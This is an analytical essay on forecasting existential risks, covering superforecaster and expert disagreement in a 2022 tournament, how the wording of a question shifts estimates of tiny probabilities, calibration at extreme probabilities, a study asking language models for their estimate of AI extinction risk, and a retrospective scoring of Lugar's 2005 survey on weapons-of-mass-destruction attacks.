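Individuals differed far more than the groups did. The AI experts' answers for 2030 ranged from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10, a ten-billion-fold difference. This tournament is the survey that titotal describes as asking about the next five years, but the question was about 2030, so the experts had about eight years in mind. For 2100, apart from two outliers, the AI experts' answers lay between about one in a thousand and near certainty.

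The gap between the groups narrows in the same way when measured as a ratio. The AI experts' median is 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030, 37 times for 2050 and 8 times for 2100. In percentage points, though, the gap widens from 0.02 for 2030 to 2.6 for 2100. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the choice of measure should depend on the purpose. Someone who multiplies the probability by the damage cares about ratios, while someone who wants to get the risk below 5% cares about percentage points. How much we can learn from survival also depends largely on the gap in percentage points, so surviving to 2030 is the least likely to resolve the disagreement, even though the ratio is largest for that year.

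Grilo (2024), in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, found that seven of 163 forecasts of extinction from AI by 2100 were exactly zero, six of them from superforecasters. Ten of 161 forecasts of nuclear extinction were also zero. Grilo reasonably supposes that these forecasters meant "astronomically low" and not "impossible". Even without the zeros, the middle 90% of AI forecasts for 2100 ran from about one in a million to 37%.

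With a spread this wide, the result depends heavily on the method of averaging. If 87 superforecasters said one in a million and one said 10%, the median would be one in a million and the mean would be 0.11%, more than a thousand times higher. For the yearly AI risk up to 2100, Grilo found that the highest of the usual averages was 22 times the lowest. The institute prefers medians, which keep one extreme answer from dominating the result but also discard the information that a few careful people were very worried.

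### Why 2030 divided people more than 2100

Much of the disagreement about AI was over when advanced AI would arrive. Two forecasters might both think that a sufficiently advanced AI would have a 5% chance of killing everyone soon after it arrived. If one gives a 20% chance that it arrives by 2030 and the other gives 0.1%, their extinction forecasts for 2030 are 1% and 0.005%, a 200-fold difference. If they put the chance of arrival by 2100 at 95% and 60%, their forecasts for 2100 are 4.75% and 3%, a difference of only about 1.6-fold.

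The tournament's forecasters disagreed about more than timing. The superforecasters gave a 1% chance that Nick Bostrom would declare by 2030 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, and the experts gave 9%. If all the risk depended on AGI arriving, this ninefold difference would still leave a factor of about 22 between their extinction forecasts for 2030 unexplained.

A survey after the tournament gave a similar result. Hadshar reports that the superforecasters who replied had given a median probability of 0.225% to extinction from AI by 2100, and raised the probability of extinction to 1% when told to assume AGI by 2070. The experts went from 2% to 6%. Sharing that assumption reduced the gap between the groups only from a factor of nine to a factor of six.

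The teams' written arguments suggest that participants also disagreed about whether an AI would want to harm people, whether governments and companies would hand it control of important systems, and whether it could kill nearly everyone if it tried. One team pointed out that two million people live in the Sahara, and that perhaps ten thousand belong to tribes with no contact with the outside world, so an AI would have to hunt down people who were no threat to it. Others replied that an advanced AI could invent weapons nobody has thought of. The probabilities of these steps multiply, so disagreements about them compound. If one person's probability is three times another's at each of five steps, their final answers differ by a factor of 243. titotal notes that multiplying several uncertain numbers tends to produce a lognormal distribution, in which the results spread over many orders of magnitude.

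Small probabilities also have no natural lower limit. titotal compares the problem with guessing the population of Tanzania. Someone who doesn't know the answer can still rule out 20 billion, because no country is that big, and a few thousand, because they would have heard of a country that small. Forecasters have no similar check when choosing between one in a million and one in a billion, and few people have any experience that would help them tell the two apart. Many forecasters gave probabilities in this range for 2030, where a vague feeling of "almost certainly not" could become almost any very small number. Asking for odds instead of percentages can also change answers enormously.

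On nuclear weapons, the superforecasters and the nuclear experts disagreed more as the outcome got worse, even for the same date:

| Nuclear outcome by 2030 | Superforecasters | Nuclear experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One weapon kills more than 1,000 people | 4% | 4.5% | 1.1 |
| More than a tenth of humanity dies | 0.5% | 1% | 2 |
| Extinction | 0.001% | 0.02% | 20 |

Only four nuclear experts answered the first question, so the close agreement there may be luck. But the Forecasting Research Institute plausibly concludes from the other rows that the groups disagreed less about the chance of a nuclear conflict than about nuclear winter, the cooling that smoke from burning cities might cause. Some participants thought a war between India and Pakistan could cause a catastrophic winter, and others doubted that even a global war would.

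Forecasters disagreed even about the base rate. Some counted the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki as one or two events in 77 years. Others started from zero, because neither bombing came close to killing a tenth of humanity, or because they thought a world war was too unusual to count. One team said the choice could change an estimate by a factor of ten or more. Others tried to count near misses such as the Cuban Missile Crisis, but had to guess how close each had come to war.

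People who rated one danger highly tended to rate the others highly too. Karger suggests that such people see the world as fragile, and that they may be right, since a badly governed world would be more exposed to every danger. They may instead just be gloomy. We can't tell which from the forecasts, but the pattern suggests that many participants relied on a general outlook rather than working out each risk separately.

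The debates changed few minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, say this is less puzzling if participants were looking for evidence to support what they already believed, rather than sifting it methodically, and felt freer to do so when an embarrassing result was decades away. In support, they report that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run, and overestimated how worried others were about the long run. The explanation could also apply to people who were less worried, since a superforecaster who puts the risk at one in a million also runs no risk of embarrassment.

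### The first 38 results

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* examined the 38 of 172 questions that had come due by mid-2025, which covered AI, nuclear weapons, bioweapons and climate technology. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* summarises the results. Superforecasters were about as accurate as experts judged on questions in their own fields. The best and worst of these groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which chance could easily produce. Both superforecasters and experts were far more accurate than the college graduates, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

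Individual participants failed to beat two simple rules: predicting that nothing will change, and predicting that the current trend will continue. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which was perhaps enough to beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule. According to the institute, the rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly.

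This makes it harder to identify good forecasters of extinction by their short-run scores. The no-change rule always predicts that humanity will survive, and if that prediction failed, nobody would be left to mark it wrong. A forecaster could do well on the first 38 questions by expecting little to happen, which works in most five-year periods but doesn't help them recognize an exceptional one.

AI was where expecting little to happen went badly wrong. These are the average probabilities that each group had given to what actually happened on four measures of AI progress:

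| Result | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The Olympiad is a yearly contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. AI systems reached its gold-medal standard in July 2025, an outcome to which the superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance. This is a rare case of an AI advance happening after it was forecast as unlikely.

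### How much one miss shows

If perfectly calibrated forecasters gave each of 38 independent events a 2.3% chance, there would be a 59% chance of at least one happening. So anyone who searches a long list of results for the worst miss will often find something like the Olympiad. By itself, that miss is weak evidence of how well the forecasters handle low probabilities in general.

The gold medal result is more informative when we compare the superforecasters with someone who made a different forecast. If a rival had given the medal a 50% chance, the result would favour the rival by a likelihood ratio of 22 to 1. That is slightly stronger than the evidence that 285 years without extinction would provide against a risk of 5.1% per five-year window, so a single unlikely event can provide as much evidence as centuries without extinction. The AI experts also thought the medal unlikely, so the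 result favours them over the superforecasters by only 3.7 to 1.

The four AI results are not independent, because the same general progress in AI lay behind all of them. Together they would favour the experts by about 65 to 1 if they were independent, and by about 3 to 1 if they were so closely connected that they counted as one result. The correct odds are somewhere between those figures, and either way the experts had a better idea of how fast AI would improve.

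An extinction forecast depends on more than the speed of AI progress. If the superforecasters' entire one-in-a-million risk of extinction by 2030 depended on AGI arriving by then, and they gave AGI a 1% chance, their forecasts imply a 0.01% chance of extinction by 2030 if AGI does arrive. On the same assumption, the experts' forecasts imply about 0.2%. A superforecaster who became certain of AGI by 2030 could therefore still put the risk of extinction by then at 0.01%. The Olympiad result doesn't contradict this, because an AI's ability to solve hard mathematics problems is little evidence of whether it would kill anyone.

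The experts' advantage also disappeared in climate technology, where both groups expected too much progress and the experts were further off. The median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts, but the actual price was $7.50. For carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, superforecasters predicted 0.32 million tonnes a year and experts 0.60 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. Perhaps specialists tend to expect their own field to move quickly, which helped the AI experts and hurt the climate experts. If so, some of the AI experts' success on the four questions was luck.

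### Accuracy and beliefs about risk

The organisers had hoped that short-run accuracy would show whose long-run forecasts to trust. Forecasting Research Institute researchers sorted the participants into four groups by accuracy and compared their forecasts of risk by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and forecast risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The most accurate forecasters were not consistently more or less worried than the least accurate.

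A modest relationship could have gone unnoticed, so this doesn't show that the two are unrelated. With 169 people, chance can easily produce a correlation of up to about 0.15 in either direction, and with 30 people, roughly the number of AI experts, up to about 0.36. The scores are also noisy because they rest on 38 questions, several of them closely related, and noise pushes a measured correlation towards zero.

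The questions also did little to distinguish the two sides. Karger's team had compared the third of participants who were most worried about AI with the third who were least worried, and found that their short-run forecasts were similar. Similar forecasts will be about equally accurate, whichever group is right about 2100. Karger likened this to the early part of a curve, where an exponential is hard to tell from a flat line, and correctly predicted in 2024 that the results would be muddled.

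In both groups, people with higher reciprocal scores, meaning they were better at predicting others' answers, gave lower estimates of risk. The five experts in the top fifth had a median of 0.24% for extinction from AI by 2100, compared with 3% for all the AI experts. If this skill went along with accuracy about the distant future, it would be a reason to favour the lower forecasts, but five people is a very small sample. Hadshar also notes that the superforecasters outscored the experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, who form a small community and often discuss forecasts with one another. Knowing one another's views would raise their reciprocal scores without showing that their forecasts about AI are accurate.

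None of this gives much reason to choose one group's numbers over the other's. In *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, Matt Clancy treated the tournament as the best available source on future biological catastrophes but warned that its forecasts could be wrong. His conclusions about the value of science depended heavily on whether he used the superforecasters' or the experts' numbers. Karger advises trying both and being less confident when the answer changes. He also warns against assuming that the truth lies between them, since both groups could be far too high or far too low.

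### What will come due in 2030

The next large set of questions comes due at the end of 2030. The Bostrom question should be among the most informative. The experts gave a 9% chance that he will have declared by then that AGI exists, and the superforecasters gave 1%. If he does, someone who started out undecided between the two forecasts should become 90% confident in the experts' forecast. If he doesn't, that person's confidence should fall only from 50% to 48%. As with the Olympiad, a "yes" would be evidence about the speed of AI progress, and a forecaster could accept it without raising their estimate of extinction risk by much.

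Other results will barely distinguish the groups, however important the events are. The superforecasters gave a 4% chance that a nuclear weapon would kill more than 1,000 people, and the nuclear experts gave 4.5%, so such an event would favour the experts by only 1.1 to 1. Both groups expected about two international health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths each. Questions about global temperatures, spending on computer research and the share of people in work will also be resolved.

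The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes a plan to compare forecasters' accuracy in 2024, 2030 and 2050. With these results, the institute can test whether people who forecast well over eight years have different views about 2100 from people who forecast well over two. A clear relationship between accuracy at the different dates would show whether skill lasts over longer periods, though not whether it carries over to forecasts about extinction.

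If humanity survives past 2030, that will provide almost no evidence about whose extinction forecasts were better. Someone who was undecided between the AI experts' 0.02% and the superforecasters' 0.0001% should lower their confidence in the experts' figure from 50% to 49.995%. Waiting longer hardly helps, since survival would lower it only to 49.7% for the 2050 forecasts and 49.3% for the 2100 forecasts.

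## Experiments on how people state very small probabilities

When people have no firm number in mind for a tiny risk, the wording of the question may determine their answer. The organisers of the 2022 tournament tested this on members of the public and found a bigger effect than they expected.

### Five per cent or one in 15 million

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 912 college graduates on the same risks as the tournament. When they answered in percentages, their median was 5% for human extinction from any cause by 2100 and 2% for extinction from AI. The 5% figure fell between the tournament medians of 1% for superforecasters and 6% for experts. In the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published, Ezra Karger said his first thought was that his team could have just asked random people on the internet.

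The team then surveyed people from the same sample again, using a different method. Respondents read ten examples of events with known probabilities, then filled in the X in a "1-in-X" chance. The examples included a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000), and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million).

| Extinction by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as odds, with examples | How many times lower |
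|---|---|---|---|
| From any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| From AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

The lower answers are almost certainly too low. A chance of 1 in 15 million by 2100 is about 1 in 1.2 billion per year, and a species with that risk would last more than a billion years on average. *Homo erectus* lasted a little under two million. The superforecasters' median for asteroids, volcanoes and other natural causes alone was about 650 times higher than the public's odds for all causes combined. No similar check rules out 5%, but it is hard to trust a number much when the same people gave it up so easily.

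### Format, examples and being asked twice

The institute switched from percentages to odds and added examples at the same time, so the experiment can't show which change moved the answers. Separating the two effects would take four groups of respondents, one for each combination of format (percentages or odds) and examples (with or without). The respondents were also answering for a second time, and some may have taken the new question as a hint that their first answer had been too high.

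Some evidence suggests that the examples affected people's answers. When Karger's team removed the lowest probabilities from the list in follow-up work, several respondents chose the lowest one left. The median of 1 in 15 million is also suspiciously close to the newborn's chance of becoming president. These people may have meant only that extinction was about as unlikely as anything on the list, in which case their answers depended more on the examples than on how likely they thought extinction was.

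The answer format could itself affect the estimates people give. To give 1 in 15 million as a percentage, a respondent has to type 0.0000067%, and hardly anyone does that unprompted. Most percentages in daily life are whole numbers, so someone who thinks an event is very unlikely may say 1% or 2% and consider that low. People mostly see "one in X" odds for lotteries and freak accidents, where X is often in the millions.

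By contrast, *Use and Communication of Probabilistic Forecasts* (2014) describes a weather-forecasting experiment by Joslyn and colleagues in which people had to decide whether to warn of winds above 20 knots. Giving the forecast as a frequency or as a probability made much less difference than whether its wording fitted the decision. But these people were given a number, while the survey respondents had to produce one themselves.

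Examples can also raise people's answers. In the interview, Karger asked Luisa Rodriguez for the chance that an American dies of a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than one in a million. He then told her that the figure for lightning was about 1 in 300,000, and she raised her estimate to 1 in 70,000. The true figure is around 1 in 50,000, so her estimate went from at least 20 times too low to 1.4 times too low after one example. This is only one person's answer to one question, but it shows how researchers can find out which method works best, by asking about rare events whose frequency they know and the respondent doesn't.

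Pavel Atanasov, a collaborator of the institute, was leading a larger experiment of this kind in 2024. Early results from a few hundred people suggested that some ways of asking produce more accurate small probabilities than others, though Karger wasn't sure the results would hold up. He also admits that going from lightning to extinction is a big step, because lightning deaths have a base rate. He would like to approach it gradually, for example by asking how likely a random person will be to die from lightning fifty years from now, when today's base rate may be out of date.

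### Would experts and superforecasters do the same?

If the tournament's forecasters were as easily influenced by how a question is asked as the public, their medians would have little value. An employee of the institute, commenting in a personal capacity, thought they would be influenced less. Most of the experts had already thought about these risks and formed views before being asked for a number, so the question is less likely to shape their answers. Superforecasters work with probabilities all the time and should be quicker to notice that 2% and 1 in 50 are equal.

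Both reasons are plausible, but a smaller shift could still be large. If the change of method moved the AI experts by only half as many powers of ten as it moved the public, their median for extinction from AI by 2100 would drop from 3% to about 1 in 26,000. When Karger described the experiment in September 2024, his team had not yet tried it on either group.

The experts' prior views may not be much protection either. An AI researcher who has said "10%" for years will probably say it again in any format, but that consistency would come from memory and wouldn't show that the researcher can tell a 10% risk from a 1% risk. A better test would ask for probabilities that experts haven't already settled on, such as the chance of extinction in a particular five-year window.

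### Why people ignore small probabilities or exaggerate them

In their 1979 paper on prospect theory, an account of how people choose between risky options, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky gave the classic demonstration that people treat very small probabilities as larger than they are. They offered people a choice between a one-in-a-thousand chance of winning 5,000 Israeli pounds and 5 pounds for certain. The two are worth the same on average, but 72% chose the gamble. When the same amounts were losses, 83% preferred to lose 5 pounds for certain rather than risk losing 5,000. This tendency helps explain why people buy both lottery tickets and insurance.

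Kahneman and Tversky thought that people either overweight a very unlikely event or ignore it altogether, because extreme probabilities are hard to grasp. Someone who has never thought about extinction may act as if the risk were zero, then treat it as a serious possibility after reading a survey question about it. Asking people for the probability of extinction may therefore change how likely they think it is.

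In 1992 they fitted a curve to the weight that people give to a probability p when choosing between gains:

w(p) = p^0.61 / (p^0.61 + (1 − p)^0.61)^(1/0.61)

This gives a 1% chance a weight of 5.5%, and a one-in-a-million chance a weight of about 1 in 4,600. The second figure is an extrapolation, because the lowest probability in the experiments was 1%.

The curve describes the choices people made in experiments where they knew the probabilities, so it doesn't show that they would state the wrong number if asked for a forecast. A voter could correctly put a risk at 0.1% and still want the government to spend as if it were 1.4%. Evidence on how people judge probabilities is more relevant to forecasts. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* (Han and Budescu, 2022) summarises this evidence, which shows that people tend to overestimate the probability of rare events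 and avoid answers close to 0% or 100%. One cause is that the scale stops at 0%. Someone who believes a risk is 1% and is out by two points can answer 3% but not −1%, so careless errors near zero mostly push the average answer up.

### When the years add up to more than the period

Tversky and Derek Koehler found another reason why small probabilities are unstable. In their 1994 paper on support theory, they asked students for the probability that a randomly chosen death was due to natural causes, and the average answer was 58%. Other students judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their average answers of 22%, 18% and 33% add up to 73%. For unnatural causes, the average was 32% for the category as a whole, while the averages for the separate causes added up to 53%.

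According to support theory, people judge descriptions of events, and a more detailed description brings more possibilities to mind. If s(A) is the support that someone finds for a description A, and B is the alternative, the probability they give to A is:

s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Spelling out the parts of an event usually raises its total support, even though the event is the same. This may also apply to a period of time, since it can be divided into parts too.

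Take an invented forecaster for whom "humanity survives" has a support of 1,000 and "humanity goes extinct within five years" has a support of 10. She gives the five-year question 10/1,010, or about 1%. We then ask about each year separately. Thinking about 2027 brings to mind a particular crisis over Taiwan, and thinking about 2031 brings to mind the AI systems that might exist by then:

| Extinction during | Support | Probability stated |
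|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 3 | 0.3% |
| 2028 | 4 | 0.4% |
| 2029 | 5 | 0.5% |
| 2030 | 6 | 0.6% |
| 2031 | 7 | 0.7% |
| Sum of the five years | 25 | 2.5% |
| "Within five years", asked directly | 10 | 1% |

Humanity can go extinct only once, so the probabilities for the separate years should add up to the probability for the whole period. Here they add up to 2.5%, but the forecaster gave 1% for the whole period. The discrepancy remains if each yearly figure is read as the risk given that humanity has survived until then. The chance of surviving all five years would be 0.997 × 0.996 × 0.995 × 0.994 × 0.993, or 97.5%, which still leaves a risk of about 2.5%. The forecaster has contradicted herself, and we can't tell from the arithmetic whether 1% or 2.5% is closer to what she would believe on reflection.

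Professional forecasters make related mistakes. In 1982 Tversky and Kahneman questioned people attending an international congress on forecasting. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and typically answered 0.14%. Another group estimated the probability of a Russian invasion of Poland followed by the same suspension, and typically answered 0.47%. The second event is a special case of the first, so it can't be more likely. A detailed story about how AI kills everyone could raise forecasts in the same way, even though each added detail makes the story less probable.

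If people neglect the length of the period, a researcher who scales up their answers about short periods should expect a higher figure than one who asks about the century directly. Unpacking the period has the same effect. Someone who says "1%" to any question about extinction will say it for one year, for five years and for a century. But five yearly forecasts of 1% imply a five-year risk of 4.9%, and twenty five-year forecasts of 1% imply an 18% risk for the century. The college graduates' median for nuclear extinction, which was 1% both by 2030 and by 2050, looks like an example of this neglect.

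The superforecasters' medians for 2030 had the opposite fault. Their figure for extinction from any cause was several times the sum of their figures for the main causes, which support theory doesn't predict. Perhaps many of them were unwilling to go below 0.01% on the general question, and the more specific questions led them to use more decimal places.

### Checking forecasts across horizons

An organiser can catch some of these contradictions while the forecaster is still there to fix them. The simplest check is that a longer window never has a lower probability than a shorter one inside it. A stricter check needs one more question. Let P(5) and P(10) be the probabilities of extinction within five and ten years, and let Q be the probability of extinction in the second five years if humanity survives the first. Then:

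P(10) = P(5) + (1 − P(5)) × Q

A forecaster who gives extinction a 1% chance in the first five years, and a 4% chance in the next five if it hasn't happened by then, has committed to 4.96% for the decade. If they answer 3% when asked about the decade directly, they have to change at least one of the three numbers, and deciding which may teach them something about their own view.

Organisers can also turn the question round and ask for a date. The tournament's forecasters and the college graduates each gave a year for human extinction. We can compare their medians with the year in which the risk would reach 50% if it stayed at the average rate implied by their forecasts for 2100:

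| Group | Extinction by 2100 | Year the risk reaches 50% at a constant rate | Median year given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 1% | about 7400 | 15,000 |
| Experts | 6% | about 2900 | 6261 |
| College graduates | 5% | about 3100 | 2500 |

None of the groups has strictly contradicted itself, because the hazard rate can change. The superforecasters' and experts' answers make sense if the danger falls after 2100, perhaps because humanity will have learned to control its technology or settled other planets. The college graduates' answers require it to rise. These are group medians, so they may not match any one person's view. An organiser could show each person the pattern their own answers imply and ask whether they believe it.

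Passing such checks doesn't make a forecast accurate. Someone who divided all their probabilities by a thousand could still pass nearly all of them. Mellers, Baker and colleagues (2017), in *How generalizable is good judgment?*, note that most studies find only a weak link between how consistent people's probabilities are and how accurate they are. But they also cite research in which forecasters took tests of logical consistency before making predictions. Giving more weight to the consistent forecasters made the group's average over 30% more accurate than a simple mean.

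In two surveys, Mellers and her co-authors gave superforecasters reasoning problems, including one about a positive cancer test in a group where only 1% of women have the disease. They also asked what number people had in mind when they read phrases such as "almost impossible", and whether the number changed with the event. Superforecasters matched or beat ordinary forecasters and undergraduates on every kind of test. Earlier work that Mellers and her co-authors cite found that superforecasters also make finer distinctions between probabilities and adjust their forecasts better for the length of the period. These results are a good reason to expect superforecasters to contradict themselves less, but a forecaster can adjust correctly for time and still start from a risk estimate that is a hundred times too low.

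### What happened to events that forecasters called nearly impossible

Short-run tournaments can test very small probabilities directly, because some events that people gave almost no chance happened. The best-documented case is the contest that the US intelligence community sponsored from 2011, through which the superforecasters became known. Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017), in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, analysed 494,552 forecasts by 2,860 people on 344 questions. The forecasters were well calibrated overall. On average they were 65.4% sure of the outcome they thought most likely, and they were right 63.3% of the time.

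Calibration was worse at the extremes. Forecasters were completely certain of the outcome in 7.8% of forecasts, but those forecasts came true only 84% of the time. In roughly 6,000 forecasts, then, something happened that the forecaster had given a probability of zero. Each of these would have received an infinite penalty under the logarithmic score. Forecasts made with 95% confidence came true 90% of the time, so outcomes given a 5% chance happened about twice as often as predicted. The overconfident forecasts were least accurate when people made them early in the forecast period, with the most time left for something to go wrong. Extinction forecasts have to be made early, because forecasters can't wait until the end of the period to see how things are going.

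Karvetski (2021), in *Superforecasters*, found a similar pattern on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site. Events that its users rated near zero, at 0.4% on average, happened 6.5% of the time, about 16 times as often as forecast. Superforecasters who answered the same 108 questions did not show this pattern. Across the whole scale, their forecasts differed from the observed frequencies by an average of 1.4 percentage points, compared with 6.8 for the public users. The company that sells superforecasters' predictions made this comparison, but the difference is large.

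This result still helps little with extinction forecasts. A gap of 1.4 percentage points is excellent for a 50% forecast, but if a 0.1% forecast were too low by that much, the real risk would be 1.5%, fifteen times as high. Karvetski doesn't report separately how many events received forecasts under 5% or under 1%, or how many of those happened, so we can't tell how accurate the superforecasters were at such low probabilities.

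The intelligence contest must have included few events that forecasters thought very unlikely, because the question writers aimed for events with a 10% to 90% chance. Very low forecasts arose mostly when forecasters disagreed with that judgment or when news came in after the question opened. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) used forecasts by 44 superforecasters from the contest's second year, covering 123 events, of which 23 happened. Even if the superforecasters had given each of the other hundred a 1% chance, those hundred events couldn't rule out a true rate of 3%. The contest's hundreds of thousands of forecasts don't change this, because most of them concern the same few hundred events.

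These results seem to contradict the psychology. Experiments find that people overestimate rare events, but in tournaments the events with very low forecasts happen too often, which means that people underestimated them. Random error can produce both. Suppose there are 1,000 events with a true probability of 0.1% and another 1,000 with a true probability of 10%, and a forecaster mistakes a tenth of each kind for the other:

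- The events that really have a 0.1% chance receive an average forecast of 1.09%, so the forecaster seems to overestimate rare events elevenfold.
- The events that the forecaster calls 0.1% happen 1.09% of the time, so the forecaster seems to underestimate them elevenfold.

Someone who reads an extinction forecast has to infer the risk from it. When the forecast is very low, the chance that the forecaster has made a mistake can matter more than the forecast itself. If one in a thousand of the people who say "one in a million" has misjudged a risk that is really 1%, and everyone else is exactly right, the average risk behind these forecasts is about 11 in a million. This is a reason to adjust very low forecasts upward, but nobody knows how often such mistakes happen, so we can't say by how much.

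Statisticians sometimes correct a group's forecasts with a formula fitted to its past results. Han and Budescu give a common version, in which p is the stated probability and γ sets the strength of the correction:

corrected p = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)

If γ is above 1, the formula moves forecasts towards 0% or 100%, and if it is below 1, towards 50%. Averages of many people's forecasts on geopolitical questions usually need a γ above 1, though some need one below. On ordinary questions the choice is not dramatic:

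| Stated probability | Corrected with γ = 2 | Corrected with γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 31% | 45% |
| 5% | 0.3% | 19% |
| 1 in a million | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 1,000 |

A value of γ chosen because it works well on elections and ceasefires could therefore change an extinction forecast by a factor of a thousand or a million, in a range where there are no results to check it against.

### Asking language models

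AI models are convenient subjects for this kind of experiment because they can answer the same question thousands of times in different wordings. In November 2026 Julian Kauk, a psychologist at the University of Jena, asked 241 models the 2023 survey question about extinction or permanent disempowerment. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* reports that the middle 90% of models gave answers between 3.5% and 15.8%. The middle 90% of the AI researchers in the original survey gave answers from 0% to 70%.

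Kauk used a single English prompt with no date in it, so the study can't show whether a different wording or horizon would change the answers. The models' estimates barely changed when he varied how much they reasoned before answering. More reasoning mostly raised the upper end of what they gave as the plausible range. Estimates differed more by price, with a typical model giving 7.0% among the cheapest models and 13.2% among the most expensive, which tend to be more capable.

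Kauk thinks the models' answers probably echo published estimates, which could explain the narrow range even if the models have no stable view of the risk. The models referred to surveys, experts or forecasters in 18% of their explanations. Published estimates are nearly all in percentages. The prompt asked for a number between 0 and 1 with as many decimal places as needed, which allowed answers as small as one in a million, but learning "about 10%" from training data wouldn't lead a model to give such an answer.

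The institute's experiment would be easy to repeat on models. Two formats, with and without examples, at horizons of five years, ten years and a century would make twelve versions of the prompt. At the scale of Kauk's study, that would be about 40,000 questions. Each question could go to a model with no memory of the others, avoiding the problem of asking the same person twice. If the models' answers fell from 10% to one in many millions when the format changed, we would know that the wording can produce such a drop without any change of opinion about AI. If the answers stayed at 10%, the models might be repeating a memorized number, like the researcher who has given it for years.

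## Five- and ten-year forecasts of catastrophe that have come due

Outcomes can never show which way of asking about extinction produces the more accurate estimate, but we can check forecasts of smaller catastrophes against what happened. Several well-known forecasts predicted that terrorists or careless scientists would cause mass deaths within five or ten years, and those deadlines have passed.

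### The Lugar survey

In late 2004 and early 2005, Richard Lugar, the chairman of the US Senate Foreign Relations Committee, sent a questionnaire to 132 experts on national security and the spread of weapons. He hoped for 50 replies and got 85, including ones from the retired general Norman Schwarzkopf and the disarmament campaigner Joseph Rotblat. Lugar recruited from the political left and right, sent several dozen forms abroad and left out serving administration officials. Respondents could skip questions, and he promised not to attach their names to their answers. He published the results in June 2005 as *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (Lugar, 2005), with a warning that it was not a scientific poll.

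The experts gave the probability of four kinds of attack within five years and within ten. The last column shows what the five-year median implies for ten years if the yearly risk is constant:

| Kind of attack | Five years: median (mean) | Ten years: median (mean) | Ten-year median at a constant rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 10% (16.4%) | 20% (29.2%) | 19% |
| Biological | 10% (19.7%) | 20% (32.6%) | 19% |
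| Chemical | 15% (20.1%) | 15% (30.5%) | 28% |
| Radiological | 25% (27.1%) | 40% (39.8%) | 44% |

The nuclear medians fit a constant hazard almost exactly. The means fit too, since at a constant hazard 16.4% over five years implies 30.1% over ten. Respondents may have assumed a constant hazard, or they may have just doubled their five-year answer. The chemical medians don't fit. Taken literally, they imply that there is no risk after the first five years, so some respondents probably paid little attention to the length of the period.

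Booker, Baxter and Scouras (2024), in *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, estimated the individual answers from Lugar's charts and looked for what explained their differences. The kind of weapon and the length of the forecast period together accounted for only 8% of the variation. Differences among respondents probably mattered far more than whether the question covered five years or ten.

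Lugar also wrote that the combined risk of an attack with a weapon of mass destruction was "as high as 50%" over five years and "as much as 70%" over ten. He didn't explain how he got these figures, and Booker and colleagues could not derive them from the averages or medians. Combining the four medians as if the risks were independent gives 48% and 67%, close enough to suggest that Lugar may have done this, although he said that the risks were connected and nobody should combine them that way. If the risks overlapped completely, the combined figure would be no higher than the largest of the four medians, which was 25% over five years and 40% over ten.

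### Whether any of the attacks happened

The ten-year questions came due by early 2015. Booker and colleagues write that none of the attacks has occurred, and they are clearly right about three of the four. The nuclear question was about "an attack involving a nuclear explosion", so North Korea's nuclear tests don't count. No terrorist caused numerous deaths with a biological weapon, and no dirty bomb, which scatters radioactive material with ordinary explosives, contaminated a major part of a city.

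The chemical question is harder to judge. Lugar asked about "a major chemical weapons terrorist attack that inflicts numerous fatalities" but defined neither "major" nor "numerous". In 2006 and 2007 insurgents in Iraq blew up trucks loaded with chlorine. At least one bombing killed more than 20 people, but the explosions caused most of the deaths, and the gas mainly made people ill. In August 2013 rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, on the edge of Damascus. The US government put the number above 1,400. The Syrian government blamed rebels, but United Nations investigators concluded that the attackers probably had access to the Syrian army's stockpile.

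On a strict reading, the answer is "no" both times, because chlorine caused few of the deaths in Iraq and a government probably carried out the sarin attack in Ghouta. But Lugar's summary of the combined risk refers to "some type of WMD attack" and doesn't mention terrorists. The Ghouta attack fits that wording, so on this looser reading the 70% forecast came true.

Whether Ghouta counts as an attack affects the result more than any refinement of the scoring. If it doesn't count, no attack happened, and the result favours a forecast of almost no risk over the 70% forecast by about 3.3 to 1. If it counts, the result favours the 70% forecast over a 1% forecast by 70 to 1. Excluding Ghouta is fairer, because the combined figure summarised four questions, three of which covered only terrorists.

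### Scoring a quiet decade

On the strict reading, the 70% forecast implied a 30% chance of what actually happened. Outcomes with a 30% chance happen often, but someone who initially thought that forecast and a rival near zero equally likely to be right should now give the survey's forecast a 23% chance of being right. This is as much evidence as 115 years of survival would provide against a 5.1% risk of extinction every five years.

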